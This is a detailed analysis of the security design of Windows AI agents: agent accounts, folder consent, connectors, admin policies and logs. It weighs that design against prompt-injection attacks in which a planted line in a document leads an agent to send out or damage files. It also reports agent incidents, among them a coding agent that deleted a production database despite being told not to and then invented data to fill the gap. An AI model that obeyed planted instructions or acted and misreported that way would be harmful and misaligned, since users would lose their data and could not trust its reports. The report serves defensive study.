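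The log's reliability would also depend on who writes the entries. Tamper evidence can reveal that someone changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was false from the start. A log that the agent writes about itself could be wrong because the model misreported what it did or a planted instruction made it leave something out. A log in which Windows records which files the agent account opened would be much stronger evidence. Even that would not prevent theft. If the agent obeyed the hidden line in the supplier's invoice, Maria could learn from the log which files it had opened, but the attacker would already have them.

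## What an agent may read, change and call

How much an attacker could take this way depends on what the agent can open. Less than three weeks after the preview began, Microsoft tightened the rules for personal files. It left the rules for apps and shared folders unchanged, and its documentation of the 2025 design sets no limit on the internet addresses an agent may contact.

### The six folders in November

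Windows keeps each person's documents, settings and app data in a profile directory under C:\Users, and an agent account has only limited access to that directory. The main exception was the six known folders. According to the November text of the support page, which Brink copied, Windows "grants read and write access" to all six if an agent needs files in the profile and the experimental agentic features setting is on. Microsoft described no prompt before Windows grants this access, and the only limit it offered was turning the setting off for the whole PC.

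One administrator's decision therefore gave agents access to the personal folders of everyone who used one on that PC. Suppose Maria's son asked Copilot Actions to sort his holiday photos. The agent needed only his Pictures folder for the job, but it could also have rewritten or deleted anything in his Documents folder.

According to Microsoft, users can see the agent's access in the folder's access control settings, so the grant apparently works like the Agent entry in the access list for Maria's invoices folder. The grant also covers known folders that the user has redirected. If the user has redirected Documents to a folder that a cloud service synchronises, the service would probably copy the agent's mistakes to their other devices.

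The day after the preview release, Microsoft described stricter controls, writing that agents "only gain access to resources you explicitly grant" and that Windows would always ask the first time an agent requested access to files, apps or other resources. But under the November support text, users gave explicit permission only by turning on the switch. Microsoft was probably describing software that testers didn't have yet, because the support page limits the prompts to later builds.

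### The December revision

Microsoft revised the support page on 5 December 2025. In builds 26100.7344 and later, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests files in the known folders. Each agent also has its own page in Settings, where Microsoft offers three options:

- With "Allow always", the agent can open the six folders whenever it needs to.
- With "Ask every time", Windows prompts the user when the agent needs the folders.
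- With "Never allow", Windows refuses the agent's requests.

The revision looks more like a change than a clarification, since Brink's copy has the older rule and Microsoft tied the new one to particular builds. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* treated it as a clarification that agents had no default access to these folders. The old sentences, including the advice to turn off the whole setting, are still on the page just above the new ones, so a reader could easily learn the wrong rule.

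Windows Latest found that users can give an agent access to all six folders or none of them. Its writer wanted two of Microsoft's agents, Researcher and Analyst, to always have access to Documents, and Copilot to ask every time. Windows lets users choose a different setting for each agent, but it can't limit Researcher to Documents.

Independent reverse engineering of a preview version of Windows supports this. Origin's *ODR* (2026) describes the database that stores people's decisions about agents. In March 2026, the database had one type of resource, "Files", and one operation on it, "KnownFolders", so it had no entry for "Documents only" or "read but don't change". To have the agent total the invoices in Documents, Maria must also let it change her photos.

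The operating system doesn't require this, because access control lists work folder by folder. In principle, Maria could choose "Never allow" and then manually add the agent account to the invoices folder's permissions. That would take some skill, and it would work only as long as Windows kept using the same agent account.

The database records each user's decisions separately, so Maria's son can't give an agent access to her folders by clicking "Allow always" on his own account. Origin also found that only SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its own services, can open the database files, so an agent that has read a planted instruction can't give itself more access by editing them. The agent probably can't click the consent button either, assuming Windows shows the prompt on Maria's desktop, which is in a different session from the agent's.

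### What an agent gets without asking

The three options apply only to the known folders. An agent in the workspace can open every app available to all users of the PC, and Windows doesn't show a permission prompt first. An administrator can limit an app to particular people or, as Microsoft suggests, install it specifically for agents. Most people set up their PCs long before they had an agent, so they probably never considered agent access when they chose "install for all users".

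An agent account can also open any folder that all authenticated users can open, which in practice means everyone who can sign in to the PC. Microsoft's example is the public user profile, where people on a shared PC can keep files for everyone to use. If Maria's family keeps its photos there, "Never allow" doesn't stop the agent from opening them.

An agent can reach personal data through a shared app even if nobody gave it access to a personal folder. Some programs store their data in a folder open to every user account on the PC. If Maria's bookkeeping program does this, the agent can start the program and see her financial records.

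This also means that moving sensitive files out of the known folders may not protect them. A new folder elsewhere on the disk may inherit permissions that admit all authenticated users. If Maria moved her tax records to such a folder, an agent could read them without the permission prompt that Windows shows for the known folders. A new folder directly inside her own profile should be safer. Microsoft wrote in the October design that Copilot Actions would need the user's authorisation to reach data outside the known folders, unless that data was open to all accounts.

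### How an agent calls a connector

Agent connectors are MCP servers that agents can use through Windows. Each function they offer has a name, a description and a list of the information it needs. Windows includes several connectors. The File Explorer connector has a function that takes a file's location and returns the file's name, size and creation time. It can also organise files and, on Copilot+ PCs (computers with hardware for running AI models), find them from a description in ordinary language. The System Settings connector can switch Windows to dark mode or troubleshoot a problem.

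The On-Device Registry lists the connectors so agents can find them. Origin counted 11 connectors that came with its preview version of Windows, plus a sample it had installed itself. The list included connectors for launching apps, handling windows and searching files.

Agents don't talk to these connectors directly. Microsoft promised in May 2025 that a proxy would check every request, and Origin traced how the registry's own program, odr.exe, does the job:

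1. The agent starts odr.exe and specifies the connector it wants.
2. Odr.exe identifies the program that started it from details such as its package name, product name and certificate. It rejects a few programs outright, including Command Prompt and PowerShell.
3. It checks the administrator's policies and the connector's manifest, the file in which the developer describes the connector and its functions.
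4. A Windows service looks up whether this user has allowed this program to use this connector. If there is no lasting answer, Windows asks the user and records the reply.
5. Odr.exe starts the connector under an agent account in a separate session and passes messages between it and the agent.

The manifest must include a fixed list of the connector's functions, and Windows checks that the list is present and valid. This is presumably how Microsoft keeps its promise that a connector can't rewrite its descriptions after the user approves it.

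Origin ran its test from a debugger called WinDbg, so Windows asked whether WinDbg could use the sample connector. The permission prompt identifies a program and a connector. If a planted instruction misleads Copilot into using a connector, Copilot is still the program using it, so any permission Maria has already given Copilot still applies.

The one blanket exemption is for programs running as SYSTEM, which skip most of the checks, including the one for consent. This fits poorly with Microsoft's principle that the system itself should have no special access to an agent. But it probably adds little risk, because an attacker who can run programs as SYSTEM already controls the PC.

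### Containment and its exceptions

Since December, connectors in the registry have run in the agent workspace by default. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, a connector running there has no direct access to the user's settings, credentials, open apps or windows, and needs permission to access personal files. It can read and write the agent's own files and run programs in the agent's session. Windows applies these limits to its built-in connectors too, so the one for System Settings must have some indirect way to switch the user's display to dark mode.

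A connector needs a package identity to run in containment, so that Windows can tell whose software it is. Developers normally get one by packaging the connector as MSIX, Microsoft's app package format. They can also distribute it as an MCP bundle, a simpler kind of package, but Microsoft warns that bundles installed directly can't run in containment. The registry hides these bundles from agents unless the user turns on the setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

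Microsoft intends this setting for testing and warns that it may expose the device to more threats. When it is on, connectors can run without containment and with more access and privileges. But a developer whose connector needs the user's own session has to distribute it without a package identity, and so has a reason to tell customers to turn the setting on.

Origin points out that MCP servers don't have to be registered with Windows, so developers can let an agent connect to one directly. The proxy, the consent prompt and the separate session may then all be missing, and the user has to rely on whatever protection the agent's developer has built.

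The registry also accepts remote connectors, which run on a company's servers, so whatever the agent includes in its request leaves the PC. Windows can check who is calling a remote connector and record the call, but it can't contain software that runs on another computer.

### One consent for every connector

Windows handles an agent's permission to use a particular connector separately from its permission to access the user's files. The decision about files applies more widely than most people would expect.

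A connector that needs files has to declare this in its package. When an agent app uses such a connector, Windows asks the user for permission but grants it to the app. As a result, Microsoft says, once the user agrees, "any MCP server used in that session will have access to the user's files".

Suppose Maria uses an agent with the File Explorer connector and a weather connector from a company she doesn't know. She agrees to share her files so the agent can find an invoice. The weather connector can now read her files too, although its developer never requested access to them and she had no reason to think it needed them.

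This undermines Microsoft's rule that developers must declare the minimum capabilities their connector needs, which should let Windows limit each connector to what its developer declared. For files, the declaration determines when Windows asks the user for permission, but not which connectors gain access if the user agrees. Separate permissions would be safer but would require more prompts, which Microsoft may have wanted to avoid.

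### Where an agent may send data

The support page has no rule about network destinations. The developer documentation lists "Access the internet" among the things a contained connector can do, with no list of approved sites and no consent prompt. Yet Microsoft writes in its overview of the registry that contained connectors "can only access approved resources". That may be accurate for files, but it can't meaningfully apply to the internet.

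This documentation is about connectors, but Copilot Actions also needs the web for jobs such as booking tickets. If Microsoft had restricted that access in 2025, it would have had a strong reason to say so, since its warning lists data exfiltration as a possible result of an attack. Microsoft did not add network rules for agents' code until it introduced MXC in June 2026.

A malicious developer could use the weather connector to steal Maria's files without planting any instructions. The connector can read the files because she shared them with the agent, and it can send them to any server because Windows doesn't limit where it connects.

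In November 2025, Microsoft announced Zero Trust DNS, which makes a PC look up internet addresses only through servers the organisation has approved. If the approved server blocks lookups of an attacker's site, any connection that depends on that name fails. But Microsoft presented this as protection for the whole PC, with no separate rules for agents. It would also be little help if the attacker collected the data through a file-sharing or email service that employees use every day.

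### What administrators can control

Microsoft announced controls for company administrators at its Ignite conference on 18 November 2025. Administrators can set these controls through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing devices, or Group Policy, the older Windows system for applying rules to many PCs. Microsoft documents four policies for agents, including one each for the agent workspace, all agent connectors and remote connectors. An administrator can leave each choice to the user or force the feature on or off.

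The workspace policy, DisableAgentWorkspaces, has a misleading name. Setting it to 1 forces workspaces on, and setting it to 2 forces them off. In the same list of policies, setting DisableClickToDo to 1 turns off Click to Do, a feature that analyses what is on the screen. An administrator who assumed that both policies worked the same way could turn on agents across a company while trying to ban them.

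The fourth policy sets the minimum security level for connectors, which can be "User in control" (the default), "Restricted" or "Bypass". At Ignite, Microsoft described a default security policy that requires packaging, signing, declared capabilities, containment and consent. It also described a more permissive policy for groups such as developers' machines. Origin found that in bypass mode, Windows skips its remaining checks for connectors that aren't packaged as MSIX, apparently including the consent check. Packaged connectors still go through the normal checks.

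These four controls apply to a whole device, so two people who share a PC can't have different rules. None of them lets an administrator list the folders an agent may open, the connectors it may use or the sites it may visit. Microsoft can evidently build finer controls, because the same documentation includes a policy with a list of apps to leave out of Recall, the Windows feature that saves pictures of the user's screen. At Ignite, the company said it planned more advanced controls for later in 2026.

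Administrators can control connectors a little more precisely by deciding which ones to install. Intune can distribute connectors packaged as MSIX, and a company could in theory offer its employees only those it has reviewed. The four agent policies work only in Insider Preview builds of the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions, so a small business that uses Windows Pro can't set them.

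### What the logs record

Besides the records tied to agent accounts, Microsoft promised event logs covering connector calls in the agent workspace, errors and changes to the registry. Origin found about two dozen event types, including one that records each call to a connector's function. Another records the program, connector and result of a consent check. In Origin's test, this event showed that Windows had allowed WinDbg to use the sample connector.

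Origin considers this logging more than sufficient. That seems fair for connectors, since an investigator could work out which agent called which function and whether the user had agreed. An agent that works by clicking leaves much less in these logs. If Copilot Actions opens a browser and uploads Maria's invoices to a website, it makes no connector call, so an investigator would need other records, such as the browser's history or the company's network logs.

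### The defaults and the principle of approval

The table shows what an agent could use by default after an administrator had turned on the experimental agentic features setting.

| Resource | November 2025 default | December 2025 default | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known folders | Read and write access to all six when the agent needs them | Windows asks first, for all six together | The administrator in November; each user, for each agent, since December |
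| Other files in the user's profile | No access without the user's authorisation | The same | The user |
| Shared folders | Whatever all authenticated users can do there, with no prompt | The same | Whoever sets the folder's permissions |
| Apps | Every app installed for all users, with no prompt | The same | Whoever installs the app |
| Connectors | Consent at first use, as announced at Ignite | Consent at first use, with packaged connectors contained in the workspace | The user, unless an administrator's policy overrides the choice |
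| Network | Internet access, with no documented limit on destinations | The same | Nobody for agents specifically; a company can restrict the whole PC |
| Administrator rights | None | None | Microsoft, through the design of agent accounts |

Microsoft's goal is for users to approve every data query and action. In November, Windows didn't meet this goal at all for the known folders, because it gave agents access to them without asking anyone except the administrator who had turned on the setting. The prompt added in December is an improvement, but choosing "Allow always" once lets an agent read and write every file in six folders until the user changes the option. "Ask every time" comes closer to the goal, but the user still approves access to the folders without seeing which file the agent wants or what it plans to do with it.

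For connectors, Microsoft promised consent "on the first occurrence", a much weaker rule than approval of every action. Agents need no approval to use shared folders, apps or the internet. None of these permissions lets Maria limit the use of her card number to particular websites, although Microsoft's least-privilege principle includes that restriction.

In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (February 2026), Microsoft promised clear prompts for apps and agents, and choices that people can review and change later. Clearer prompts would help users understand what they are sharing. Changing a choice later would limit an agent's future access, but it wouldn't recover anything the agent had already copied or sent.

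Neither would solve the problem of timing. Windows asks Maria for access before the agent opens her supplier's invoice, when the agent's only instruction is her request to total the invoices, so she has good reason to agree. By the time the agent reads the hidden line, it already has permission to open everything else in the six folders.

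## What researchers and commentators said in late 2025

Most of the published criticism dates from the second half of November 2025, after the preview release but before Windows began asking for consent to open the known folders. Dan Goodin collected several objections in a report for Ars Technica, including one from Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher. Beaumont compared Microsoft's warning to its warnings about macros, small programs that people can store in Office documents.

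Security specialists were a minority of the commentators. Many of the others were technology writers, some of whom disliked AI in Windows whether or not Microsoft could make it safe.

### Dislike of AI in Windows

According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware*, Microsoft executive Pavan Davuluri had talked earlier in November about Windows becoming an "agentic OS", and users' reactions ranged from scepticism to hostility. Many complained they had barely accepted Copilot, let alone an operating system full of agents.

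Around this time, the head of Microsoft AI also answered critics who think AI isn't very good. Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks* quotes him as finding it "mindblowing" that people are unimpressed by AI. His comment doesn't address whether an agent is safe with someone's files.

OSnews called the new tools "insufferable and dumb". It also praised Microsoft for learning from Recall, but the praise was almost certainly sarcastic, because OSnews quoted the warning about data theft and malware immediately afterwards.

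A Windows Latest writer combined the two kinds of complaint, asking why Windows is the test bed if agents are risky enough to need separate accounts and isolated sessions, and why this is happening now, when people are already tired of AI. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Windows gives every person a separate account too. The writer attributed the timing to competition from Apple and Google, which is plausible but doesn't make the design any better or worse.

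### Warnings and the Office macro precedent

Macros can automate work in a spreadsheet, but they can also install malware. For years, when someone opened a document with macros, Office showed a warning with a button to enable them. Attackers emailed malicious documents and gave recipients some reason to press the button. Beaumont's comparison suggests that the warning about agents will also fail, because people who want the feature will click past it.

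Office macros are a good test of whether warnings work, because Microsoft eventually stopped relying on a warning to protect users from them. In February 2022, it announced that Office would block macros by default in documents from the internet, though it briefly reversed the change in July, according to Wixey in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*. Wixey describes malicious macros as a long-standing favourite of attackers, so the years of warnings had evidently not put them off.

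The block had a much larger effect. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that attackers' combined use of VBA macros and the older XL4 kind fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA alone, Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's counts as just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. Campaign counts don't show how many people received a malicious document, because one campaign can send a handful of emails or a great many.

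Microsoft announced its block on XL4 macros in October 2021 but only began rolling the changes out in 2022, so some attackers probably switched before Office blocked anything. But they switched because they expected macros to stop working, so their switch was still an effect of the block rather than the warning.

Many attackers switched to other file types. Over the same months, their use of ISO files (disk images) rose by more than 150% and their use of Windows shortcut files by 1,675%, according to Information Security Buzz. The Record explains that Office decides whether a document came from the internet by checking for a label called the Mark of the Web. One way attackers tried to get around this check was to wrap a malicious file in a disk image or archive, because the file inside didn't always carry the label.

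The macro precedent supports Beaumont on warnings, but it also supports Microsoft's decision to leave the experimental agentic features setting off by default. In that respect, the setting is more like the 2022 block, a default that worked against macros, than the old warning.

The Windows setting stops resembling Office's macro block once someone turns it on, because it applies to the whole PC. Office's block applies to each document separately, so a company can keep using macros in its own spreadsheets while Office blocks those in a stranger's email. After Maria turns on the Windows setting, her agent can open her own budget and a stranger's invoice in the same task, and the 2025 design applies no stricter rules to the invoice.

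Microsoft couldn't copy the macro block exactly. Office can show a document without running its macros, but an agent can't total an invoice without reading the text, which is where the attack is. Windows could still use the Mark of the Web, for example by preventing an agent from sending anything out after it has opened a marked file. That would be a cruder version of the rule David C favours, and it would interfere with many ordinary jobs, such as filling in a form that someone has emailed.

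### Approval by habit

Critics also doubted that approval prompts would help. Aftermath called human approval "far from fool-proof" and asked what the point of an agent was if a person had to approve its decisions. It wrote that people would have to approve all of them. That was Microsoft's stated goal, but the preview did not work that way. Goodin's report raised the problem that people get used to prompts and approve them without thinking.

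The best published measurements come from Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent for programmers. It originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%.

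Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reader would have approved those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The important measure is how often people approve dangerous commands, and Anthropic reports an experiment that tested this.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

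Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These numbers may not apply directly to Windows. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people handle prompts badly. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Windows also prompts users much less often than a coding agent does, and its question (may this agent use your files?) is easier to understand than a shell command.

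So Maria would probably be more attentive than the testers were late in their sessions. But attention wouldn't help her much, because Windows asks before the agent has read the invoices. If she gets tired of being asked, she can choose "Allow always", the Windows equivalent of "don't ask again".

More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about the quality of the work rather than its safety, but people seem to read the plans. Microsoft's principles for agents also include letting users approve a plan.

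Approving a plan has the same timing problem, though. Maria might approve a plan to open the invoices, add up the totals and save the result. The agent would find the hidden line only later, while carrying out the plan. Her approval would protect her only if something outside the model stopped the agent when it tried something that wasn't in the plan, such as sending an email.

### Whether anyone would notice an attack

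Goodin's report also included the objection that even experienced users have trouble detecting these attacks. If that is right, it undermines Microsoft's early advice to turn the setting on only after understanding the security implications, because understanding the risk can help someone decide whether to have an agent but doesn't let them see hidden text.

In its documentation, Microsoft relied mainly on people supervising the agent. Neither the critics nor Microsoft gave any measurement of how well people supervise Copilot Actions. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command even though they saw it in writing and were asked directly for a decision. Supervising Copilot Actions is very likely harder, because users would have to pick out a few wrong clicks among many ordinary ones, on a desktop they may not be looking at.

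Privacy Guides' *Windows Copilot Hacks Itself to Steal Your Data in a Single Click* (2026) describes a flaw in another Copilot feature that let a web page plant instructions in the assistant's permanent memory without leaving anything in a file or log for security software to flag.

Shankar Krishnan, co-founder of the AI security company PromptArmor, told SC Media that an agent's access to files and apps greatly increases both the data an attacker can steal and the number of places where an attacker can plant instructions (spatwei, *New Agent Workspace feature comes with security warning from Microsoft*).

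The two increases are hard to separate in Windows because Maria can share both her Downloads and Documents folders or neither. Downloads is full of files that other people wrote, and Documents contains things she would not want those people to have. This may be the most useful criticism anyone made of the preview, because Microsoft could address it by asking for consent for each folder, without first solving prompt injection.

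### Who takes responsibility

Another criticism in Goodin's report was that the warning shifts liability from Microsoft to the user. On this view, the industry doesn't know how to stop prompt injection or hallucination, so it warns customers and leaves them responsible for the consequences.

This claim about Microsoft's motives is hard to test. The warning is a paragraph on a support page, and whether it would protect the company in a dispute would depend on its contracts and each country's law. Liability aside, Microsoft had good reason to publish the warning, since releasing the agent without it would have been much worse. Windows Latest and HotHardware gave the company some credit for its openness. TechRadar pointed out that Microsoft had been discussing these attacks since the year before and had designed the Windows features with them in mind, so the warning was not its only response.

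The criticism is more accurate about who has to deal with the risk in practice. Microsoft's promise to defend the security boundaries around the workspace doesn't cover an agent that misuses files it has permission to open. Users therefore bear much of the risk and have to judge which documents and websites are safe for an agent to read.

Krishnan complained that Microsoft gave customers "very little meaningful recommendations" for managing the risk. He works in a business that benefits from concern about AI security, but his complaint is fair because Microsoft declined to tell Ars Technica how users could protect themselves.

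### Optional for now

Windows Latest was glad that the features were optional, but added "for now", and used the same words about a new Copilot box that can replace the taskbar's search box. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sparks Security Fight Over AI Agents* quotes a post that dismissed the off-by-default setting and the need for an administrator as "token safeguards".

The second judgement seems too harsh, because the macro episode shows how much a default can matter, and an agent that hasn't been turned on can't follow hidden instructions. The worry about the future is more reasonable, because Microsoft (2025) promised on the support page to add more granular security and privacy controls before general availability, but did not promise to keep the setting off by default after that.

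Microsoft responded to the public outcry over Recall by delaying its release and making the feature opt-in. Enough pressure from critics can therefore lead to a more cautious default.

Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, uses an automated check to decide which actions can go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) on 24 March as a research preview for one type of subscription, and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several plans, though people who had already chosen a different default could keep theirs. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on those plans.

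Anthropic's setting went from an optional preview to the default in less than five months. The comparison with Windows isn't exact, since Anthropic's customers had already chosen to use an agent and the change only affected how often it asked them for permission. Anthropic also had test results that it said favoured the new default. Still, the change shows how quickly a company can make an optional setting the default once it has evidence that people find the more cautious one tiresome.

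### What an attack could leave behind

*Copilot Actions Expands Every Threat Vector Microsoft Already Fucked Up* criticized the agent workspace for being neither a virtual machine nor Windows Sandbox, which deletes its contents after use. An agent account, by contrast, can remain after the task ends.

This matters most if an attack manages to run a program. A planted instruction could make the agent save a malicious program in its own profile and set it to start whenever the agent account signs in. If Windows keeps the profile, the program could run again the next time Maria gives the agent a job, even if every document in that job is harmless. It would have whatever access the agent had, but still not Maria's rights.

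There isn't enough evidence to say how likely this is. The leftover profiles that Microsoft acknowledged came from Intune on company PCs with Endpoint Privilege Management, which lets employees run approved programs with extra rights. They don't show what Windows deletes on an ordinary home PC.

Wiping the workspace wouldn't remove everything, either. The instructions in Copilot's permanent memory that Privacy Guides described survived even re-enrolling the device.

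### What administrators can find and turn off

Companies also worried that administrators might be unable to find the PCs where someone had turned the feature on, or to restrict it. Microsoft replied that administrators could control the feature with Intune or other device management software. It had announced those controls at Ignite.

Administrators who force the workspace off by policy have little need to search for machines where it is on, because an employee's attempt to turn it on should have no effect. The policy worked only on Insider builds, but this mattered little in 2025 because the workspace was limited to those builds too. The policy's lack of support for Windows Pro was the more serious gap.

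By April 2026, Microsoft had also documented a policy that removes the Copilot app, and this one does work on Pro. But it is a poor way to stop people from using Copilot Actions. It removes the app only if Microsoft 365 Copilot is also installed, the user didn't install the Copilot app themselves, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. An employee who uses the agent every week would keep the app, and one who lost it could reinstall it.

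Microsoft's reply was less complete on how administrators could find PCs where the feature was already on. A policy changes the setting but doesn't list those PCs. Administrators could probably make a list by using their management software to check the registry value that stores the setting. Agent accounts also leave visible folders in C:\Users, alongside everyone else's.

Administrators' questions listed for a later Microsoft event on managing AI in Windows include whether agents run as the user or under a separate identity, whether Windows logs their actions separately, and whether a company can enable AI features for some people but not others. Microsoft had already answered the first two in its 2025 announcements. On the third, a company could enable the agent workspace on selected devices, but not for only some of the people who share a device.

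### The case for the design

Some commentators were less critical. Andrew Cunningham, also at Ars Technica, saw signs that Microsoft had learned from Recall. HotHardware called containing agents "probably the right direction". Windows Latest wrote that the architecture "looks smart" on paper but would "live or die on execution", and that one serious exploit could undo much of the trust Microsoft was trying to rebuild.

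HotHardware based its concern on accidents, not attacks. It described three from 2025:

- Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after its user had told it not to touch production, then filled the gap with thousands of invented users.
- Google's Gemini CLI tried to reorganise some folders, moved files to a directory that didn't exist and destroyed them.
- A user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reported that it had deleted the contents of an entire drive.

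These cases are a fair test of containment, which should limit the damage from an agent's mistakes as well as from an attacker's instructions. The Antigravity accident would probably have been smaller in the agent workspace, because a standard account can't delete Windows or another person's private files, although it could still empty the folders Maria shared. The Gemini accident could still have happened there in much the same way, since organising files is one of the jobs Microsoft suggested for Copilot Actions and the agent needs permission to move them. Containment would not have protected the Replit database if the agent had a legitimate way to sign in to it.

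HotHardware also imagined agents with "broad system permissions", which is wrong for this design, since agent accounts have no administrator rights.

The Recall comparison can also be checked against Microsoft's response to the backlash, which was to make each person's consent a firm requirement. Recall is unavailable on company-managed PCs unless an administrator allows it. Even then, according to Microsoft's policy documentation, administrators can't start saving pictures of the screen on an employee's behalf.

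Microsoft applied only part of that lesson to agents. The setting is off by default, as Cunningham's view would suggest, but one administrator can turn it on for everyone who uses the PC, and a company can force the workspace on by policy. On managed PCs, the workspace policy defaults to "User in control", whereas Recall is unavailable to employees by default. Turning on the workspace is less intrusive than recording someone's screen, because nothing happens until a person gives an agent a task. But the November preview had no consent prompt for personal folders, while Recall required users to make that kind of decision themselves.

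## What the layers stop, and what attacks on similar agents found

Microsoft's critics in 2025 argued mostly about warnings and prompts, which only help if users read them. The rest of the design has to work even when users ignore them. Suppose Maria asks Copilot Actions to sort her Downloads folder and approves the Windows prompt to let the agent use her files. One PDF in the folder came from a stranger and contains planted instructions. The agent opens it to see what kind of document it is and follows the instructions.

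Not every agent would obey injected instructions, and tests of similar agents give some idea of how often agents do. But David C's method is to assume the worst about the model, then ask what an attacker could do with its tools.

### One PDF and four kinds of harm

The table applies that method to the design as of December 2025. "Prevents" assumes the attacker has no unpatched Windows flaw to exploit.

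| Layer | Reading files outside the granted folders | Sending out a file from inside them | Damaging or encrypting granted files | Installing software for the whole PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent account | Prevents, together with the ACLs | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents |
| ACLs | Prevent, except in folders open to all users | Do nothing | Do nothing | Prevent changes to protected system folders |
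| Separate session | Prevents the agent from looking at Maria's screen instead | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents the agent from clicking in an administrator's session |
| Consent to use files | Does nothing | Prevents only if Maria refuses beforehand | Prevents only if Maria refuses beforehand | Does nothing |
| Approval during the task | Adds little | Limits, if the agent asks and Maria refuses | Limits, if the agent asks and Maria refuses | Adds little |
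| Logs | May record the attempt | Record connector calls, but few clicks | Record connector calls, but few clicks | May record the attempt |

If the instructions in the PDF tell the agent to open files elsewhere in Maria's profile, such as her browser's saved passwords, Windows blocks the attempt even if the PDF has persuaded the model, because the agent's account doesn't have permission to open them. The agent also runs in a separate session, so it can't see what Maria has open on her own screen.

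The agent is allowed to read a tax return in Documents, however, because Maria's consent covers all six known folders. The design does least to prevent the agent from sending that file to a stranger, since Microsoft documented no limit in 2025 on the sites the agent can visit. Maria might still stop the upload if Copilot Actions treats it as sensitive and asks her. Otherwise, she may be able to work out from the logs what the agent sent.

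*RecreationWorld* (2026), a research project, describes a test environment in which agents recreate software from a reference copy that they can see on screen but not open. On Windows, its agents also run under a separate account, and ACLs explicitly deny them access to the protected folders. The environment adds another layer by using Windows Firewall to block every outgoing connection except those to the model and, where necessary, to the servers that look up internet addresses. This is meant to keep agents from cheating, but the same rule would stop Maria's agent from uploading her tax return to an ordinary website. Sorting a folder doesn't require the web, so the rule wouldn't interfere with this job, though it would make booking a table impossible. Microsoft's later execution containers do add network rules.

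Damaging files is almost as easy as sending them. Moving a file requires creating it in one folder and removing it from another, so read-only access would not be enough. Windows can't distinguish a sensible move from a destructive one. The account and the ACLs limit how far the damage spreads, but not within the six folders. Controlled Folder Access might stop an unfamiliar program from encrypting the files there, but it may not stop a trusted app that the agent is operating. A backup that the agent account can't change would help more, but it isn't part of the agent design.

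The agent has neither the administrator rights nor the password needed to install software for the whole PC. It could still run a program that needs no installation.

### Crossing a boundary and misusing access

So Windows blocks the two harms that require rights the agent doesn't have, but largely permits the two that use rights Maria gave it. This difference also determines what counts as a flaw in Windows.

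A program in the workspace crosses a security boundary if it reads Maria's clipboard or uses a bug to gain administrator rights. A patch can close that route on every updated PC, regardless of the instructions in any document a model reads. But an agent that uploads Maria's tax return hasn't crossed a security boundary, so there is nothing to patch in the session or the ACLs.

Other designs have the same limitation. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that controls which capabilities an agent may use, and acknowledges that planted text can still induce "a harmful action that is nevertheless permitted by the granted task policy". The paper reports tests of the software's boundaries separately from results with real models. That makes sense, because a 1% failure rate would mean a file permission was broken, but would put a model among the better ones at resisting planted instructions.

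Boundaries matter when an attacker tries to break out of the workspace. But an attacker can misuse files the agent has been granted access to without breaking out, so much depends on how likely the model is to obey planted text.

### How rare failures add up

Suppose a hostile document has a 1% chance of misleading the agent. If the agent opens *n* such documents and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 documents and about 63% for 100. To keep the risk over 100 hostile documents below 1%, each document's chance of misleading the agent would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

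The calculation is an illustration, and it counts only hostile documents. Most people would take a long time to encounter 100 of them. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or roughly one per 78,000 addresses. A target could receive far more than that rate suggests, because an attacker can email them a new document every day.

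Independence is the weaker assumption, and published test results provide a check on it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so the assumption is roughly right for ten attempts but far off for 100.

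VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, 200 of them would almost certainly have included a success.

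Attackers break fewer scenarios than the formula predicts because their successes cluster. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 from 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of the successes were in the same scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If they had been independent and spread evenly, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios.

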